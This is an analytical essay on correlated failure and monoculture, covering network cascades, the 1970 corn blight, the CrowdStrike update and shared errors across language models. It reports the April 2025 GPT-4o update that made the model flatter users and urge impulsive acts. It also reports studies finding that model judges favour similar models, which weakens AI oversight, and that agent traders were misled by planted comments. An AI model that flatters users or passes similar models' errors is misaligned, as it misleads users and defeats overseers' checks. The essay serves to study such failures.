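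Ravi Venkatesan, a former chairman of Microsoft India, used Perrow's theory in the Hindustan Times to explain the outage. The theory fits this case better than the 2003 blackout. Several small faults combined in a way nobody had planned for, and a safety feature spread the damage. However, the evidence comes from Microsoft, which has an interest in presenting the outage as bad luck. Testing mostly on weaker machines was a choice, and a different choice might have revealed the defect.

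Microsoft had also seen a failure spread this way before. In October 2025, a faulty configuration change disabled part of the network that delivers content for Azure, its cloud service. ITPro's *The Microsoft Azure outage explained* reports that traffic became unbalanced across the remaining machines, which widened the outage. The danger of moving traffic from failed machines to working ones was therefore foreseeable in 2026, even though the particular combination of faults was hard to predict. Microsoft now plans to divide the gateway's capacity into separate portions and make its failure zones smaller, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026). This is close to the modular redesign that Perrow recommended.

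### Connections as cushion and channel

The link between Microsoft's two gateways was meant to protect Teams, but it also carried extra load to a gateway with a hidden defect. Economists have studied the same double effect among banks. Suppose a bank fails while owing 100 units, and each of its lenders can survive a loss of up to 15. If the bank borrowed equally from two lenders, each loses 50 and fails. If it borrowed equally from ten, each loses 10 and survives. But if the bank owed 200, each of the ten would lose 20 and fail.

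*Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (Daron Acemoglu, Asuman Ozdaglar and Alireza Tahbaz-Salehi, 2015) proves that, in a model of equal-sized banks that lend to one another, the safest network depends on the size of the shock. A bank in the model that cannot repay in full divides what it has among its creditors in proportion to what it owes them. When a shock is small, the safest network is one in which every bank lends equally to every other, and the most dangerous is a ring in which each bank borrows from only one neighbour. Once a shock is large enough, the fully connected network becomes as fragile as the ring. Banks in groups with only weak links between them then do better, because losses mostly stay inside one group.

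The sociologist Duncan Watts found a related pattern in 2002, using a model that can describe the spread of failures or ideas. *Local cascades induced global contagion* sets out Watts's assumptions. Each member of a random network has a threshold, the share of its neighbours that must switch before it does, and no member switches back. If the threshold is one fifth, a member with five neighbours switches as soon as one of them does, but a member with six needs two to switch first.

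*Threshold Cascade Dynamics in Coevolving Networks* explains that when one member of a network switches state, the change can spread through the whole network only if the average number of links lies between two limits. Below the lower limit, the network is split into separate pieces, so the cascade cannot reach most of it. Above the upper limit, most members have so many neighbours that one switch hardly affects them. However, *Contagion on complex networks with persuasion* notes that if enough members switch at the start, large cascades happen whatever the members' threshold for switching. A dense network can thus withstand many separate small failures for years and still collapse when a large number happen at once.

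Neither model covers systems that need each other to work. Power stations need computers to control them, and the computers need electricity. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) models two random networks, A and B, in which every node in A depends on one node in B and vice versa. A node works only if its partner works and it is still connected to the main body of its own network. Removing some nodes from A disables their partners in B. This cuts off other nodes in B, which disables their partners in A, and so on until the failures stop or nothing is left.

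How much damage a random network can survive depends on the average number of links per node, a. A single network keeps a connected core if more than 1/a of its nodes survive the initial failure, while two interdependent networks need more than about 2.46/a to survive. With an average of four links per node, a single network can lose almost 75 per cent of its nodes at random before the core disappears, but the interdependent pair can lose only about 39 per cent.

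The review *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020) also explains that the core of a single network shrinks smoothly to nothing, while interdependent networks collapse abruptly. In the example with four links, about 31 per cent of the nodes are still working at the critical point, and slightly more initial damage leaves almost none. Operators who watched only the number of working nodes would have little warning, but they might still have some time. Buldyrev and colleagues also found that failures go back and forth through more rounds when the initial damage is close to the critical amount.

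Engineers cannot assume that a rule of thumb from one of these models holds in another. In Watts's model, a network is more stable if some members have many links and others few, according to *Heuristic Strategies for Persuader Selection in Contagions on Complex Networks*. Buldyrev and colleagues found the opposite for interdependent networks with the same average number of links. A well-connected node in one network may depend on a poorly connected node in the other, so it fails when that node is cut off.

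The model of interdependent networks also assumes that every node depends completely on its partner, with no batteries or manual controls to keep a power station or a computer going for a while. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010) gives a hypothetical example in which the failure of one power station blacks out more than half of a system. The model leaves out load as well. In 2003, the lines in Ohio were still connected to the grid when overload shut them down, and the alarm software had stalled without losing power.

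The blackout confirms that connections can either spread a failure or help contain it. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force found that the cascade advanced through the areas with the fewest transmission lines and stopped at denser, higher-voltage networks to the south and west, which could absorb the surges. Disconnection also helped most of New England. It lost its links to the failing grid but had enough power stations of its own to maintain supply, partly because automatic equipment quickly cut some demand.

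Connections between AI systems can limit a failure or spread it. If an AI service fails and its users can switch to several others, small failures do little harm as long as those services have spare capacity. The same connections become dangerous when the failure is large enough to overload the alternatives, or when the alternatives have the same defect. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) applies research on interdependent networks to AI systems and infrastructure. Its example is an AI system that controls the water supply for the data centres that run AI systems, so that each could bring down the other. The paper also states that higher levels of interconnectedness imply more vulnerability, which is reasonable for circular dependence of this kind but not true of connections in general.

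## Does changing a whole population at once make it fragile?

Failures can also happen together without spreading. If a thousand machines run the same defective program, one kind of input can stop them all, even if no machine is connected to another. A monoculture is a population whose members share a component and therefore its weaknesses. Failures are correlated when they occur together more often than they would if they were independent. A monoculture can form over years, as farmers switch to a popular seed, or within minutes, when a company sends an update to all its customers or replaces the AI model behind its service.

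Several writers on risk claim that changing a whole population at once makes it fragile. The claim runs together four properties of a change:

- It is fast if it reaches most of the population before anyone can notice a fault and stop it.
- It is wide if it reaches a large share of the population.
- It is uniform if it leaves the members with a component that can fail in the same way in all of them.
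- It is hard to undo if people cannot restore the earlier state in time and at a bearable cost.

A change can have some of these properties without the others. A phone maker can update every handset overnight and reverse the update the next day. A country can take decades to move all its payments onto one computer system and then be unable to replace that system.

### Local harm and ruin

The best-known version of the claim concerns genetically modified organisms (GMOs). Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, distinguish harm that stays local from harm that spreads through a whole system and cannot be reversed. They accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis for local harm. If an action could end in ruin, a loss from which the system never recovers, they want its proponents to show that it is safe. They apply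 this rule to GMOs but not to small amounts of nuclear power, because a reactor accident does its damage in one region. Perrow, who looked at the worst a single accident could do, would have banned nuclear power.

In their case against GMOs, Taleb and colleagues argue that a new variety in traditional breeding starts in one place, and a harmful one dies out there before it can spread far. This filter works only if change is slow enough. They argue that a company bypasses this filter when it engineers a plant and sells it worldwide, and that planting a single crop over large areas makes any mistake far more dangerous.

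They also argue mathematically that a small risk of ruin, taken repeatedly, becomes a near certainty. Because ruin is permanent, they count its harm as infinite, so no benefit can outweigh even a tiny chance of it.

Both steps need further assumptions. Repetition leads to certain ruin if the risk stays the same each time, but if it starts at 1 per cent and halves with every repetition, the total never reaches 2 per cent. Refusing a technology may also carry a tiny chance of ruin. If ruin counts as infinite harm, both choices then have infinite expected harm and the method cannot rank them. Taleb and colleagues reply to one such case, the risk of famine without GMOs, by blaming hunger on bad economic and agricultural policy. They also treat risks that have existed in nature for billions of years as practically zero. Neither reply helps with a choice between two new risks. The New England Skeptical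 Society (2014) called the argument mathematically rigorous but too absolute and biologically naive.

The biological objections are more specific. Parrott Lab, a plant research group at the University of Georgia, points out that no crop variety grows everywhere, because breeders have to fit each one to local temperatures, soils and day lengths. Few if any plant diseases grow everywhere either. If someone could create a plant that took over the world's fields, conventional breeding should be able to produce it too. Farmers can also use chemicals to protect a crop until breeders have a resistant variety. *The nonsensical GMO pseudo-category and a precautionary rabbit hole* argues that GMOs are not a coherent category, so applying precaution to them as a group is meaningless.

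Trevor Charles, who reviewed the paper from a biologist's point of view, complained that it conflated GMOs with monoculture, although farmers can have either without the other. In *Response to review by Trevor Charles re: Precautionary Principle* (2014), Taleb and colleagues answer that they had listed the two as separate causes of risk and that GMOs have helped to promote monoculture. They also dismiss many of his requests for biological evidence, arguing that nobody needs to know carpentry to work out the odds at roulette. The statistician Andrew Gelman, who is generally sympathetic to Taleb, liked this reply (2015). But those odds are right only if the wheel is fair, and checking that may require knowing how it was built. Similarly, biologists are needed to judge whether a crop failure would stay local, because that depends on where the plant and its diseases can live.

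### Change that outruns the way back

David Manheim, who studies catastrophic risks, proposes more broadly in *The Fragile World Hypothesis* that if technological development continues indefinitely, systems will become so fragile that a shock large enough to cause complete collapse is almost certain to come.

Speed matters in this argument because it prevents society from returning to an earlier, safe version of a system. Technology changes quickly and failures are rare, so a flaw can survive several generations of a system before it does any damage. By then, society may be four or five versions past the last safe one. Companies have scrapped the old equipment, the workers who understood it have left, and other systems have come to depend on the new version.

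Manheim also explains why uniformity can be hard to see. Car makers had tried to protect themselves against parts shortages. But when a pigment factory closed after the 2011 tsunami in Japan, they discovered that having several suppliers of metallic paint didn't protect them, because all of those suppliers bought pigment from that factory.

He says his hypothesis would fail if new technology in every critical system favours robustness over efficiency, if society becomes so rich that it can easily afford robustness, or if weak points become easy to find. He also concedes that modern computer networks are not fragile in this way, because engineers designed them to tolerate faults, although only the faults they expected. This concession matters because computer networks have changed quickly and spread almost everywhere, which shows that rapid or widespread change does not inevitably make a system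 fragile.

A newsletter from The Bulwark, an American political publication, applies the claim to AI and jobs. It argues that complex systems can adapt to almost any change that comes slowly enough, but that sudden shocks can overwhelm them. The writer would not worry if AI displaced many office workers over twenty years, but does worry about the same change in five or ten. The writer is right to compare the speed of the change with the time people need to adapt, but how long a labour market needs is an empirical question that a comparison with ecosystems cannot answer.

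### The arithmetic of uniformity

Suppose an organisation runs a thousand sites, each with a 1 per cent chance of failing on any day. If the failures are independent, about 10 sites fail on an average day, with a standard deviation of about 3. A repair crew that can handle 20 failures a day will fall short roughly once in two years. If one shared cause makes all the sites fail together, the average is still 10 a day, but all 1,000 fail on one day in 100 and none fail on the other days. When they do fail, the crew can handle only 20 of them that day.

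Most real populations lie between these extremes. For n sites that each fail with probability p, where the correlation between any two sites is ρ, the standard deviation of the number of failures is √(np(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)ρ)). In the example, a correlation of only 0.01 raises it from about 3 to more than 10. Adding more sites does not reduce the standard deviation below about 1 per cent of the number of sites.

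Since the average number of failures is the same, uniformity is worse only if harm grows faster than the number of failures. Taleb and colleagues define fragility by this kind of growth. In their example, a fall from 10 metres injures a person more than ten times as badly as a fall from 1 metre. If harm grows with the square of the number of failures, the expected harm is about 110 units a day for the independent sites and 10,000 for the uniform ones. The shared component would have to fail about ninety times less often to bring the uniform sites' expected harm down to that of the independent ones.

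Uniformity can also make a system safer if the system needs every part to work. A building is secure only if every lock holds, so a thousand doors with different locks give a burglar a thousand chances to get in. In Manheim's basic model of such a system, N parts fail independently with probabilities F₁ to F_N, and the chance that the system fails is 1 − (1 − F₁)(1 − F₂)…(1 − F_N). If a thousand parts each have a 1 per cent chance of failing on a given day, the system is almost certain to fail that day. If the parts can only fail together, the chance is 1 per cent. Diversity is protective instead when the system can work with some of its parts missing.

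### The arithmetic of speed

The share of a population exposed to a fault before people stop the rollout is roughly the rollout rate multiplied by the response time, up to 100 per cent. If a company with 1,000 sites updates 1 per cent of them an hour and takes three hours to notice a fault and halt the update, it exposes 3 per cent, or 30 sites. If it updates every site at once, it exposes all 1,000, however quickly it responds. Many software companies therefore use staged rollouts, sending a change to a small group and watching what happens before widening the group.

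A staged rollout catches only faults that appear while it is under way. If a fault appears after a delay, the exposed share is the rollout rate multiplied by the sum of the delay and the response time. The defect behind Microsoft's Exchange Online outage took more than three months to cause trouble. A rollout at 1 per cent an hour finishes in a little over four days, so it would have ended long before then. The early group also has to resemble the rest of the population, and Microsoft's test machines did not.

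### The corn blight of 1970

American corn shows the damage a hidden fault can do after a slow rollout. Seed companies make hybrid corn by crossing two lines, and they have to stop the female line from pollinating itself. Workers used to pull off its tassels by hand. From the early 1960s, many companies instead used female plants with Texas male-sterile cytoplasm, which kept them from producing working pollen. A plant inherits its cytoplasm, the part of a cell outside the nucleus, from its female parent, so the hybrids that farmers grew had the Texas type too. Bauer's *The Corn Blight Problem* estimates that 85 to 90 per cent of the corn grown in 1970 contained it, while Purdue University's *Corn Blight Watch Summary* (1974) gives about 85 per cent.

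Farmers planted many different hybrids, but this shared trait made the plants highly susceptible to a new race of the fungus that causes southern corn leaf blight, until then a minor disease in the United States. Bruns (2017), in *Southern Corn Leaf Blight*, reports that researchers found the mutation in the Philippines in 1961 and that it reached the Corn Belt, the main corn-growing region of the Midwest, in 1969. Yellow leaf blight also provided a warning. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Yellow Leaf Blight of Corn* (2025) describes an experiment with corn lines that were genetically identical except for their cytoplasm. The plants with Texas cytoplasm were susceptible to the disease, and the others were resistant.

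The new fungus spread through the south-eastern states between late February and June 1970, and by late August it had reached Minnesota and Ontario. Bauer puts national production about 700 million bushels below the forecast of 4.8 billion. Farmers harvested 71.7 bushels an acre instead of the expected 83.1. He attributes this loss, about 15 per cent, to blight, although his figures also include the effects of severe drought in some areas. *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* (2024) puts the loss at about 16 per cent, or $8 billion in current terms.

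Most of the susceptible crop survived because the fungus also needed warm, damp weather, and the drought in the western Corn Belt held it back. A shared weakness does harm only when something exploits it, but a wide monoculture makes it easier to exploit. Suppose that each diseased plant would infect three others on average if every plant were susceptible. If only 30 per cent are susceptible, it infects 0.9 and the outbreak dies out. If 85 per cent are, it infects about 2.5, and the outbreak can grow until it runs out of plants or the weather changes.

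The corn blight supports what Taleb and colleagues say about monoculture but not what they say about breeding. They say that mistakes in conventional breeding die out locally, but this corn was bred without inserting genes, and a harmful trait still spread through most of the national crop. Seed companies had used the trait for about a decade before the new fungus arrived, and until then it had not looked harmful. A slower rollout would have exposed fewer fields only if it had taken much longer than a decade.

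#### Going back to the old seed

Researchers had identified the cause and a possible solution by late summer 1970, according to the plant pathologist Jerald Pataky. Plants with normal cytoplasm resisted the fungus, and seed companies could still produce them. Bauer reports that in 1971, outside the deep South, growers planted 5 to 20 per cent more resistant seed than expected, with more in the areas the blight had hit hardest.

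Accounts differ on how much resistant seed helped. Bauer attributes the milder epidemic of 1971 mostly to the weather, because a warm, dry spring allowed early planting and a cool, dry spell in July and August slowed the fungus. Poneleit and Evans (1971), in *Kentucky Hybrid Corn Performance Test*, credit the seed for the improvement in Kentucky, where susceptible plants still suffered severe damage. Both can be right, since more farmers had resistant seed in some states than in others. National yields in 1971 were the highest on record. Pataky says the solution was in place two years after the epidemic, following a single cycle of seed production.

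North Dakota State University's *Maternal Inheritance and Maternal Effects* notes that companies had to go back to removing tassels by hand and that the replacement hybrids did not perform as well. But the old method still worked, and people still knew how to use it. Manheim's worry about losing the ability to go back did not come true here, even though the new seed had dominated for years.

*Reconsidering the Lessons Learned* treats the epidemic as bad luck that followed from a useful advance, not as a grievous error by breeders. That is fair to the people who adopted the cytoplasm in the early 1960s, but less convincing for 1969, when scattered fields in three Midwestern states were already showing unusual damage. Even then, the industry could not have replaced most of the seed for 1970, because companies grow each year's seed the year before. It needed at least a full season to respond,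 which was long enough for the fungus to cause an epidemic.

### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

CrowdStrike, an American security company, makes Falcon, a program that monitors computers for signs of attack. Falcon runs deep inside the operating system, so a fault in it can crash the whole machine. At 04:09 Coordinated Universal Time on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent Windows computers a small file meant to help Falcon recognise new attack methods. The file referred to 21 pieces of input data, but the software supplied only 20. When Falcon tried to read the 21st, it read memory it should not have, and Windows crashed.

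CrowdStrike withdrew the file at 05:27, after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million Windows devices had crashed, less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines. The change was narrow compared with the one in the corn crop, but CrowdStrike's customers included airlines, hospitals and banks, and many had to cancel flights or appointments. A count of machines therefore understates how wide the change was, and it matters less than how many essential services rely on the machines that fail.

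A bug in CrowdStrike's checking software let the file pass, and staff were confident because similar files had worked since March. Customers could run an older version of the main Falcon program as a precaution, but this did not protect them because CrowdStrike sent files of this kind to everyone at once.

If the company had updated 1 per cent of the machines an hour and reacted just as quickly, the file would have reached about 1.3 per cent of them. That is about 110,000 machines, assuming a full release would have reached only the 8.5 million. With fewer crash reports, the company might have responded a little more slowly, but it would very likely still have noticed 110,000 crashed computers.

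Withdrawing the file protected only the machines that had not yet received it. The change took minutes to make but days to undo, because many of the other machines crashed every time they started, before they could download a correction in the usual way. Technicians had to start these machines in a special mode and delete the file, often after finding a recovery key for an encrypted disk. CrowdStrike reported on 29 July, ten days after the update, that about 99 per cent of its Windows installations were back online.

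### When should everyone get the same repair at once?

In both cases uniformity also sped up the repair. The finding that normal cytoplasm resisted the fungus applied to every cornfield in the country, and the instructions for deleting the faulty file worked on every crashed computer. Unrelated faults would each have needed their own diagnosis. Manheim accepts that combining duplicate code into one shared version will probably mean fewer bugs and easier maintenance, although the remaining bugs will have wider effects.

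Updating quickly has a similar advantage. In May 2017, the WannaCry worm spread between Windows computers through a flaw that Microsoft had patched in March. The patch blocked that route of attack, but many owners, including parts of Britain's National Health Service, had not yet installed it. A slow rollout can leave most machines with a weakness that attackers already know about, and publishing the patch can help them find it.

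Simple arithmetic shows when each danger is greater. Let q be the chance that an update is defective, T the company's response time in hours, and h the chance per hour that attackers damage an unpatched machine. If the company spreads the update evenly over D hours, a defective update reaches a share T/D of the machines, and the average machine waits D/2 hours for protection. When D is at least as long as T, and a defect does as much damage to a machine as an attack, the expected share of machines lost is about

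qT/D + hD/2.

A longer rollout reduces the first term and increases the second. The total is lowest when D = √(2qT/h). Suppose 1 update in 1,000 is defective, the response takes three hours, and attackers reach 1 unpatched machine in 100,000 each hour. The best rollout then lasts about a day and has an expected loss of about 0.024 per cent, compared with 0.1 per cent for releasing the update to everyone at once. If attackers reach 1 in 1,000 each hour, immediate release is better.

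Staging is generally the better choice when h is below q/(2T), meaning that a machine is less likely to be attacked over twice the response time than the update is to be defective. This formula covers only average losses. If harm grows disproportionately with the number of failures, a company should stage more cautiously than the formula implies, unless the attack it fears could also hit everyone at once, as a worm can.

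A company hardly has to choose between the two dangers when a fault appears immediately. CrowdStrike's file crashed computers almost as soon as they received it, so a half-hour trial on a few thousand of them would probably have revealed the fault, and attackers would have gained only that half hour. Seed companies, however, could have grown their new hybrids in trial plots for most of the 1960s without finding the weakness to corn blight, unless they had brought in the fungus from the Philippines. Keeping some of the old seed is a more useful precaution against a fault like that.

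## Do AI systems fail together?

AI systems can share a weakness, as corn plants or Windows computers can, but whether they do depends on what they have in common. Copies of one model are identical, so if one handles an input badly, the others usually will too. Applications from different companies may run on the same model, each with its own instructions and safeguards. Models that rival companies trained separately may still make the same mistakes, because they learned from much the same text and by similar methods.

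### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, the language model behind ChatGPT, sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI shapes a model's behaviour partly through reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score the model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI initially assessed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably made this worse, because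 people sometimes favour agreeable answers. Like the faults in Perrow's system accidents, the changes did harm only in combination, although OpenAI's staff had already discussed sycophancy as a risk.

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated tests, whose results generally looked good, and gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update based on the users' response and later called that the wrong decision.

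OpenAI began rolling out the GPT‑4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. It did not say how many people used the new version, but its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's total at 500 million users a week. Staff monitored the update for two days and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. Late that night, to limit the harm quickly, they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that free users had the old version back by 29 April and that paying users were due to get it later that day.

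OpenAI made its first correction more than three days after the rollout began, by which time everyone had the update. If it had spread the rollout evenly over ten days and reacted as quickly, it would have exposed about a third of users. But a slower rollout might not have helped much. OpenAI had already tried the update on a small group, and the group's approval was part of the problem, since people who enjoy flattery don't report it as a fault.

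The GPT-4o update was much easier to reverse than CrowdStrike's faulty file, because the model runs on OpenAI's own servers. But the rollback could not undo anything users had done on the model's advice.

### Many products, few suppliers

Other companies build products on foundation models such as GPT-4o. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) write in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insuring AI, that over 80 per cent of deployments depend on three providers. The lead author works for an AI insurance company, which has an interest in drawing attention to such risks. If the figure is right, the largest provider must supply at least 27 per cent of deployments. A fault at that provider could do a great deal of damage, but that minimum is far below the roughly 85 per cent of American corn that had the same cytoplasm in 1970. Each provider also offers several models, so its customers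 do not all use the same one.

A provider's failure can cause an outage, which customers notice immediately, or it can make a model worse while the model still answers on time. Shelby (2026) calls the second kind silent degradation in *The AI Resilience Gap*, a study of financial firms in the United Kingdom. Monitoring that checks only whether a service is running will not detect it, and the provider may change the model without telling its customers. The GPT-4o update was this kind of failure, because ChatGPT kept working throughout.

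A survey published by British regulators in November 2024 found that about three quarters of financial firms used AI, and that foundation models made up about a sixth of the uses. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee named reliance on a few AI providers as a possible source of systemic risk.

Firms can protect themselves by switching suppliers or by doing without AI for a while. Shelby gives the example of a bank that uses a chatbot for customer service but still has a staffed call centre that can take over. Another bank replaces its rule-based system for monitoring payments with an AI model and scraps the old rules, so it has no fallback if the model fails. Shelby argues that a fallback is unusable without staff, skills and practice. He proposes a way to classify such dependencies but does not count how many firms could switch.

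Switching also does little good if the replacement makes the same mistakes.

### Do separately trained models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a question wrong. On a public leaderboard with 349 models and 12,032 multiple-choice questions, the average across pairs of models was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a second public leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, it was 60 per cent, compared with 33 per cent at random.

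Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when they had different makers and designs. One model from Google and one from Writer, another AI company, gave the same answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. Such a close match may mean that they have a common origin. If so, a customer who switched from one to the other would gain almost nothing.

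Random choice is a low baseline for agreement, however, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and two models may both choose a tempting one without having anything else in common. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore estimates how much agreement to expect from a pair based on how other models answered the same questions. This correction helps explain why models agree, but it matters less for the consequences, since two systems that make the same mistake fail together whatever the reason.

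Software engineers ran into the same problem before language models existed. Nancy Leveson and John Knight tested 27 programs that people had written independently to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict, because some inputs are hard for everyone. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies this finding to software that one AI model writes and another checks. Let b be the chance that the first model makes an error on a given task, and t the chance that the second misses it. The average chance that an error gets through is

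E[bt] = E[b]E[t] + Cov(b, t),

where E means the average over all tasks, and the covariance, Cov, is positive if the same tasks tend to defeat both models. Suppose that a tenth of tasks are hard. On those, the first model errs 55 per cent of the time and the second misses 55 per cent of errors, while on the rest both figures are 5 per cent. Each model then has an average failure rate of 10 per cent, so independent failures would let through 1 error per 100 tasks. The real figure is 3.25.

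Some evidence from actual code suggests that AI systems fail together. Ghanem cites an analysis of about 331,000 programs written by nine models. At least 62 per cent of the programs had vulnerabilities, and every model made broadly the same coding errors. He also cites two preprints from 2026 that repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment using AI coding systems and found substantial common failures. But he grants that nobody has yet measured whether AI systems that write, defend and test the same software all fail together.

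#### Does the similarity grow with capability?

Accurate models agree with each other often simply because both are right. Two independent models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will agree on at least 81 per cent of questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with the measure

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

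where the expected agreement is that of independent models with the same accuracy. A value of 0 means that two models agree no more than independent ones would, and higher values mean that their mistakes are more alike. The measure counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. It also uses the probability that each model gives to every option, so it does not treat a near tie as a firm choice.

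Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each with the models in its group from other developers. On both sets of questions, the more accurate models' mistakes were more alike. Question difficulty explained little of this trend.

This weakens the common safeguard of having one model grade or supervise another. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge answers from 39 models and found that the judges favoured models similar to themselves, even after allowing for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71 per cent of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67 per cent of a Llama model's, although the smaller Qwen model had scored 41 per cent on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the Llama model 51 per cent. Kim and colleagues found a similar bias, which arises because a judge that would give the same wrong answer will mark it as right.

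Most of the models in those two studies are now old, but later work also finds shared errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) asked models to choose the better of two answers. The errors of the most advanced models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between versions of Google's Gemini. The average correlation between an advanced model and an open-weight one, which anyone can download, was only 0.07. A company that wants a second opinion may therefore learn more from a weaker but different model than from another leading model. The pattern was less consistent on a second set of questions, where the Gemini models were about as correlated as the open-weight ones, and the experiment could not identify the cause.

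In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast the answers to 568 questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. The paper gives a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but this comes from earlier research, so the comparison is rough. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on rough numerical estimates and found a correlation of 0.59 between the errors of different models. At that level, averaging 30 estimates reduces random error only as much as averaging 1.65 independent ones. Errors were not noticeably more similar between models from the same family than between models from different families.

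*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found the opposite pattern when it compared models' deviation scores on 62 tasks. The scores of the two best models, Claude and Gemini, were almost uncorrelated (0.12), while those of a group that did worse had an average correlation of 0.90. This is only one pair of models, but it shows that capable models need not share their mistakes on every kind of task. The trend that Goel and colleagues found is fairly well supported for multiple-choice tests but much less certain elsewhere.

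### When a better algorithm makes decisions worse

Shared judgement can do harm even if no system malfunctions. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) prove this with a model of two companies that each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each company can rank the candidates with its own evaluator or use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both companies the same ranking. The companies hire in random order, and each takes the available candidate it ranks highest.

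If two rival companies use the same hiring algorithm, whichever hires second gets the algorithm's second choice. Its own evaluator would judge the candidates afresh and might pick out a good one whom the algorithm underrated. Under the conditions of the proof, a company therefore prefers its own evaluator to an equally accurate algorithm that its rival already uses.

Now suppose that the algorithm improves until a company whose rival uses it would do equally well with the algorithm or its own evaluator. If both companies go back to their own evaluators, the first loses nothing from its own switch and gains from its rival's, because the rival chooses less accurately and leaves better candidates behind on average. The same is true for the rival, so both would do better if neither used the algorithm. But if the algorithm improves very slightly more, each company does best to use it whatever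 the other does, and both end up worse off than if neither did.

The losses in their examples are small. In one with three candidates, the total value of the people hired is about 4 per cent lower than if both companies had used their own evaluators. In another, with three companies and four candidates, each company's average result falls from about 0.552 to 0.551. The effect disappears under one standard model of ranking errors, and a much more accurate algorithm leaves everyone better off. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculated the possible loss in a closely related model and concluded that monoculture is "not that bad".

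Kim and colleagues tested these ideas by having 20 language models rate real résumés. In one simulation, 20 companies each picked a model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interview, compared with the 0.3 per cent expected if each company had chosen applicants independently at random. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable. In another simulation, companies made the best hires when they used the latest models. These models were more correlated with one another than a random selection of models, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of diversity.

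Raghavan has since become more sceptical of the case against monoculture. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that some of the usual objections fail and the others are not decisive, and they warn against relying on a quick analogy with agriculture. They consider decisions such as hiring and lending, where each mistake harms one applicant, so their argument is less reassuring for systems in which many mistakes add up.

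### Language models as traders

A financial market is such a system, because everyone's orders move the same price. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market with AI agents placing orders. AI agents are AI systems that pursue a task over many steps and act on their decisions.

Their model divides each agent's order into two parts. One responds to the gap between the asset's price and its true value, and so pushes the price in the right direction. The remainder covers everything else, such as reactions to recent trends or news. If the remainders have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the average remainder of N agents has variance

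(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

Only the first term shrinks as N grows, because individual quirks cancel out. From the behaviour of real language models, Ross and colleagues estimated σ² at 0.021 and ρσ² at 0.010, which implies a correlation of nearly 0.5. The variance of the average remainder is about 0.011 for ten such agents and 0.010 for a million. For ten independent agents, it would be 0.002.

These estimates come from giving seven models 64 market scenarios and comparing the parts of their orders that the price gap did not explain. More capable pairs of models were more strongly correlated, and coming from the same company made no significant difference. This evidence is weaker than the statistics make it look. Each model appears in six of the 21 pairs, so the pairs are not independent observations. The unexplained part of an order is also not always a mistake, since two agents that react sensibly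 to the same analyst's report count as correlated too.

The market had one asset, whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. Ross and colleagues gradually replaced traders who bought and sold at random with agents running on one of three models. The more agents there were, the closer the price stayed to the true value. The agents behaved alike, but their similarity helped because they were right.

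Then the researchers gave every agent eight comments in each round, all claiming that the stated value of the asset was 25 to 30 per cent too high. With these comments, adding more agents made the price less accurate. In a market made up only of agents, the average error was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three models, traded in the right direction only 42 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent when the comments were harmless.

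The experiment shows the danger of a shared false source more clearly than the danger of similar models. Ross and colleagues gave every agent the same claims and told it to trade on the lower value. People who believed those claims would have sold too, and the simulation had no human traders for comparison. Each market also used only one model, so the results do not show whether a mix of models would have been safer.

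The researchers varied the proportion of agents in the market but not the total number of traders, so the prediction that shared errors persist in a large population rests on the formula and on samples of two to eight models. Three models are also too few to establish the title's claim that better models can make a market riskier.

### Shared mistakes and simultaneous failures

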